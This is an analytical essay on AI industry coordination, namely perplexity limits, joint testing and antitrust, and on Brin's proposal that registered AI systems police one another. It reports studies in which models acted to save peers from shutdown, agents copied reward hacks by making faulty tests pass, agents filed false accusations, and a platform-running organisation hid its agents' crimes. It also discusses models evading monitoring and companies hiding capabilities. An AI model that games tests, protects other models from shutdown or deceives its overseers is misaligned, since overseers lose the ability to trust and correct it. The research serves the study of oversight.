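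OpenAI's history supports this objection. Mowshowitz observes that the company's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time, including models that reason before answering. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so a limit would have more effect now.

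Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers an estimate of how much a limit on pretraining would slow progress. Among openly published reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of open models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a year of normal progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply directly, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

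Kaplan also objects that companies could easily cheat on the measurement by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while it stays as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A company could also cheat more subtly. Suppose a model's loss is 0.68 and the minimum allowed is 0.70. If its developer trained it to give one token in every thousand a probability of one in a billion instead of one half, its loss would rise to 0.70 and it would pass. To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

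Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely than pretraining to make models act in ways people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments in this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow progress and make models less safe.

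Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit barred them from using. After a year, a company that broke the agreement could apply a year's discoveries at once. In the repeated game, this makes T grow as long as the limit lasts, so an agreement that held easily at first could become unstable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly from AI itself, which would speed up this accumulation. Larsen and colleagues want to restrict research on such methods too, but still think a limit on perplexity would do more good than harm if a reasonable outsider judged compliance.

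Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as one of several measures. He would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company could not stay within limits on these just by shifting effort from one stage of training to another. But they are harder to measure than loss, and two companies could disagree in good faith about whether a model had exceeded the limit.

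### Cases of rivals cooperating

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI's o3 behaved well on most of the tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

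A rival is well suited to testing a company's models because it has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look. But two companies that expect to test each other again might also learn to be lenient with each other. The arrangement also depended on goodwill. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, citing its terms of service, though it said access for safety testing would continue. The tests covered models already on the market, so they could not have revealed a dangerous model that either company was using internally.

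The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. Both also brought forward their own move to newer, unaffected standards to the first half of 2027.

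The conditions for cooperation were unusually good because each company would have known immediately if the other had published the method, and publishing would have brought little beyond prestige. A secret training run, by contrast, could take months to discover and bring a much larger reward. The companies coordinated their disclosures but did not promise to limit their models.

Six AI companies went a little further at the end of September, when they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord at least gives the companies a place to negotiate, since Altman has suggested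 that they discuss perplexity as part of the standards they agreed to develop under it.

### Antitrust

Customers normally benefit when companies compete to release better products, and American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The condition for cooperation given earlier also explains how price-fixing cartels survive. A promise to pause if a rival pauses may be the best strategy in the game, but a plaintiff could present it as an invitation to collude.

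On 18 September 2026, days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, since each company is free to slow its own work. This may be one reason to have companies adopt limits individually, as Pachocki proposes in Kaplan's account. But a limit that a company adopts on its own and can drop at any time gives its rivals less assurance.

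Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument by a society of engineers that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Justice Department had also challenged an agreement about technology in 1969, when it accused American carmakers of using a joint research arrangement to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting it.

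Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such a waiver, and most of those who replied opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026).

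Guidance from regulators could make joint testing and the exchange of incident reports much less risky, because neither has to restrict what companies sell. It would offer less protection for a shared limit on training. Regulators can say which agreements they will not challenge, but private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue and, under American law, collect three times their losses if they won. A waiver would protect companies better, but it might also protect discussions of prices or product launches unless officials supervised the talks.

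Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the limit itself, as Amodei proposed in November. Companies would then be bound by law instead of by an agreement with their competitors, and the government could punish a company that exceeded the limit without the others having to start racing again.

### Incumbents and outsiders

A limit written by the leading companies may also protect their position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which is ahead in the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals when they get in its way. He also thinks that industry should not design its own supervision, because monitors have power over banks only when governments require monitoring and can impose heavy fines.

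Whether a limit favours the leader depends on its form. Suppose one company's models score 150 for capability and another's score 140. If the rules let both improve by 5 points a year, the second company stays 10 points behind. If the rules forbid anyone to go above 152, the leader soon has to stop and its rival can catch up. Pachocki's common limit is of the second kind, so it would restrict the leader most. Compliance costs, however, are a greater burden on smaller companies. An audit regime that costs $50 million a year is a minor expense for Anthropic or OpenAI, but would take half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million.

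Companies outside the agreement are a harder problem. In September OpenAI warned that dangerous capabilities will not stay within a few frontier laboratories. But bringing in more companies makes cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose members split a market equally, and a member that cheats takes the whole market for one period, after which everyone earns nothing. Cooperation lasts only if members value the next period's profit at least 0.5 times as much as the current period's when there are two members, 0.8 times with five and 0.9 times with ten.

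Leaving companies out of an agreement limits how much time its members can gain. If the nearest outsider is six months behind, the members can stop completely for six months before it catches up. If they instead continue at half speed, it catches up in a year, during which they make six months of ordinary progress. Either way, they gain six extra months. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China trailed the United States by roughly that much between 2022 and 2025. Outsiders that copy the leaders' methods would slow down too, which might lengthen the delay. But the extra year or two that Amodei wants would probably also require restraint from Chinese developers, which American companies cannot secure by agreeing among themselves.

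## Using AI systems to hold other AI systems to account

Embedded evaluators and rival companies can watch an AI developer, but they may struggle to follow thousands of AI agents working faster than any person can read. David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, wants AI systems to do much of the watching. In his WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposes dividing advanced AI into distinct, registered individuals and rewarding these rivals for detecting and exposing one another's misconduct, a method he calls reciprocal accountability. People and other AI systems would refuse to deal with any AI system that did not register.

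### Where the idea comes from

Brin takes the method from human institutions. In court, each side's lawyer looks for flaws in the other's case, and businesses and scientists have similar reasons to find their rivals' mistakes. In *Science as the ultimate accountability process* (2025), he supports cash rewards for people who expose scientific fraud, though he admits that the critic is sometimes wrong. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he adds democracy and sports to the list and accepts that someone has to write the rules, because competition without them soon breaks down.

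An essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies future technologies, traces this way of thinking to *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. On this view, making AI safe resembles raising children and giving them a good society to join. The essay quotes Brin, who wants a society of minds instead of one perfect mind because, he says, nobody has found a way for a single mind to cure its own delusions.

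*Contemplating life* (Brin, 2024) complains that most experts imagine only three futures: a few companies or governments control AI, it copies itself everywhere, or it merges into one dominant system. Brin compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and proposes separate AI individuals of roughly equal strength as an alternative. He also doubts that built-in ethical rules would hold. He argues that a very intelligent system would treat its rules as a lawyer treats a statute, and that only other systems with the same skills could catch it.

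Brin calls rivalry the only method that has ever restrained powerful people, which is an overstatement. Lawyers can restrain each other because a judge decides between them and the state enforces the decision. AI systems would need equivalents of the judge and the state to restrain each other in the same way.

### Identity

Under Brin's plan, each advanced system would have a registered name and a "soul kernel", a part of the program that stays in one piece of hardware while the rest runs anywhere. Customers and other AI systems could query the kernel to confirm whom they were dealing with. A less capable system would need a registered one to vouch for it. Brin wants the kernel tied to hardware because he expects future AI to be able to forge purely digital identities. He thinks the refusal to deal with systems that lack this identification could spread faster than any law.

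*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can currently create further agents without registering them, although a company has to register a new subsidiary. The person legally responsible may not know that the new agents exist.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity that a register might establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI's actions to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting agent with consistent goals, which the law could punish or reward directly. In the paper's example, a home assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. A good register could show who owned each system, but it would not settle whether the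 copies were one culprit or many.

People would need to check for themselves which owner and hardware a system's name refers to, and whether the system using that name has changed. Checking for changes is harder. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that there is no accepted standard for when a modified system becomes a new one, so a system's past record might not still apply after it is modified.

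### Whether AI systems would report one another

Brin proposes rewarding AI systems that inform on other AI systems with memory, processing power or access to physical resources. He thinks people would not need to define every kind of misconduct in advance, because the systems could report new kinds as they appeared. But people would still have to decide which reports earned a reward.

Systems with similar training may also make similar mistakes. A thousand copies of one model, each registered under its own name, may all overlook the same flaw, as human overseers do when they rely on the same company report. Brin concedes that AI systems could easily split into separate units but that it might be hard to keep those units separate and competing. If a register recorded each system's developer and base model, a rule could require a system from a different family to check any serious accusation.

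AI systems might also protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight leading models and found that all of them sometimes acted to save another model from shutdown, although nobody had asked them to. The rate reached 99% in some cases, and the behaviour was stronger towards more cooperative peers. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause could be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Rivalry might weaken this tendency, but models sometimes protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative. AI systems might be especially reluctant to report one another if a report usually led to shutdown.

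Competition authorities undermine loyalty among cartel members by offering leniency to those that report the cartel. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion in 2016 because it had revealed a price-fixing cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues propose similar leniency for AI agents, with full immunity for the first to report and smaller benefits for later ones. Each agent in a group then has a reason to report before another does. The method works only on agents that try to avoid the penalty.

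### How cheating spread among AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what AI agents do when they can see one another's misconduct. The 17 preregistered experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted again in every new round.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests checked for a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

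| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' work, all of it honest | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| In networks of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In networks of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

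When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied it, so they were probably learning a method from the record as well as treating the acceptance as permission.

The 94% comes from a single OpenAI model, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The network figures are also of limited generality, because cheating spread on one programming problem but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second.

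Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When agents could see one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team's chat cut that to 12, and two cut it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

These experiments did not reward agents for exposing a teammate or penalize them for a false report, so they do not test Brin's incentives. Many agents that saw misconduct joined in, and those incentives would have to overcome that tendency. Vaid also scripted the warnings, so the results measure how agents respond to a warning, not how often they would volunteer one. Reporting a broken test is also easier than accusing another agent, because an accusation might bring retaliation.

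The results still suggest that informers should send their evidence to a judge first, because an accusation that shows every agent exactly how someone cheated could teach the others to cheat. The judge also has to act before the cheat earns approval, since a later correction undoes only part of the damage.

### False accusations

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave agents a reason to report one another. They simulated three competitions, in which agents marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents were bad actors. Some of these had been trained only on bad material unrelated to the competitions, such as harmful medical advice. In the simplest version, any report removed the accused agent from the competition.

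The badly trained agents soon filed false reports against competitors without being taught to. In the marketing and chatbot competitions, the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing competition, the same kind of agent made mostly accurate reports, because a rival that overfished reduced everyone's catch. Rewards for reporting may therefore work best when the misconduct also hurts the agent reporting it.

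Suppose an agent gains 10 if the judge upholds its report, gains another 100 if the report removes a rival, and loses 30 if the judge rejects it. If the judge wrongly upholds a false report with probability e, an agent that can remove a rival gains on average by lying when 110e > 30(1 − e), or when e is above about 0.21. If removing a rival were worth nothing, e would have to exceed 0.75. Raising the penalty for a rejected report from 30 to 200 would deter lying until e reached about 0.65. But an honest agent that thought its accusation had a 60% chance of being upheld would then stay silent.

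Ye and Steinhardt found the same tension. When they removed every agent whose report failed a check, they also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. Their most consistent method gives each informer a reliability score instead:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of an informer's reports that a checker has confirmed, f is the number the checker has rejected, and k sets how heavily rejections count. A new informer starts with a score of 0.67. With k at 3, one rejected report halves the score, and restoring it takes 6 confirmed reports. After three rejected reports, restoring it takes 36. The system investigates an accusation only when the combined scores of the accusers are high enough, so it gradually ignores agents that lie.

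This method came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, though no method was best in all of them. The scores depend on the checker, which was a small AI model. If the checker makes systematic mistakes, honest informers lose influence while dishonest ones keep it. People would have to test the checker regularly on cases whose answers they know.

### Who judges

The largest gap in Brin's proposal is that he declines to say what a court for AI systems would look like. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) shows how much depends on the judge. In its simulated town, ten AI agents from three organisations could commit "crimes" such as intimidation and theft. One organisation ran the platform, which blocked crimes, kept the only log and ruled on complaints.

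No crimes occurred while the organisation that judged complaints was honest. When the researchers programmed it to cheat, one of its agents committed 71 crimes. The organisation upheld none of the 42 complaints about its agents and all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. Rivalry among the agents did not correct this. The victims kept complaining to the same organisation, and no agent proposed expelling any of its members, although the rules allowed it.

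The same tricks failed when every organisation kept and checked its own copy of the record. The researchers designed the record system they were testing, and this result largely follows from its design. Even so, the comparison suggests that AI systems should not be able to convict one another on evidence that only one party holds, and human overseers would need their own copy of the record too.

A copy of the evidence is little use to people who cannot understand it. Brin hopes that rivalry among AI systems will still work after human regulators can no longer keep up, but by then people may be unable to tell whether a verdict is fair or merely convenient. His comparison with lawyers suggests a partial answer. A judge who could never have uncovered a complicated fraud can often decide the case once opposing experts have narrowed it to a few documents. Similarly, an AI accuser could point to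 a single log entry or a test that people can repeat.

People could also re-examine a random sample of verdicts. If 5% of an AI court's verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. But reviewers would also have to recognise the mistake, and even with enough time they might not if the AI systems on both sides and the court shared the same wrong assumption. Until people can show that such reviews work, AI systems are better suited to presenting evidence to human judges than to replacing them.

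### What a penalty means to an AI system

A penalty deters only an actor that responds to it. In an earlier version of the simulated town, an agent gained 80 points from a crime and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. The shared record let Hyland-Wood and colleagues prove 92% of reports, compared with 42% when they relied on witnesses. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the gain from the crime. Even if every report had been proven, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

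Even a larger penalty might not have stopped the main offender. It received 54 of the 57 penalties, and a penalized agent typically committed its next crime one hour of simulated time later. The main offender had instructions to create conflict, and it treated a report as more conflict. Agents who reported crimes became targets of further crimes. All the agents used one Grok model, and a single character committed most of the crimes, so other AI systems might respond better.

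Penalties can work on systems that learn from them. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high together. When the researchers built a penalty for above-average prices into the learning process, the collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. But many language-model agents retain nothing from a penalty once their task ends. For agents without memory, *Deliberative Curation* (2026) treats sanctions as containment, such as slowing down the agent and alerting its operator. This is closer to deterrence by denial than to punishment, and the operator may learn from it even though the agent cannot.

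Copying weakens penalties further. Suppose misconduct is worth 50 to a group of 100 identical copies with the same goal, and the chance of punishment is 0.2. To deter it, the penalty has to exceed 250. If the group's computing power is worth 1,000, split equally among the copies, and the court shuts down the one guilty copy, the group loses only 10.

Arbel and colleagues would therefore aim penalties at the resources the copies share. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own but AI systems run. It would hold the money and compute its AI systems need, sign every action with a secure digital certificate, and pay damages when it caused harm. A fine of 300 would then hurt every copy that relied on the company's compute, and whichever system was in charge would have reason to watch the others. However, an A-corp with only 200 in assets would be judgment-proof, because it could not pay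 the full fine.

Brin's harshest penalty is exclusion. Nobody would deal with a system that lost its kernel until it found a trusted new host or offered a convincingly improved version of itself. Responding to one of Brin's earlier essays, the writer Michael Anissimov objected that an AI might not care about an invitation to join society. People evolved to care about belonging to groups, he argued, but an AI would care only if someone designed it to. The Foresight Institute essay replies that the plan does not rely on gratitude, because the advantages of belonging are so great that a rational AI would want them anyway.

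That reply is reasonable for a system that has to buy its compute and electricity from others, but not for one that can take what it needs, or one whose owner supplies everything in the hope of winning a race. For exclusion to work, people would have to keep control of the chips and electricity, and their governments and companies would have to refuse to shelter an outlaw system even when it was useful to them.
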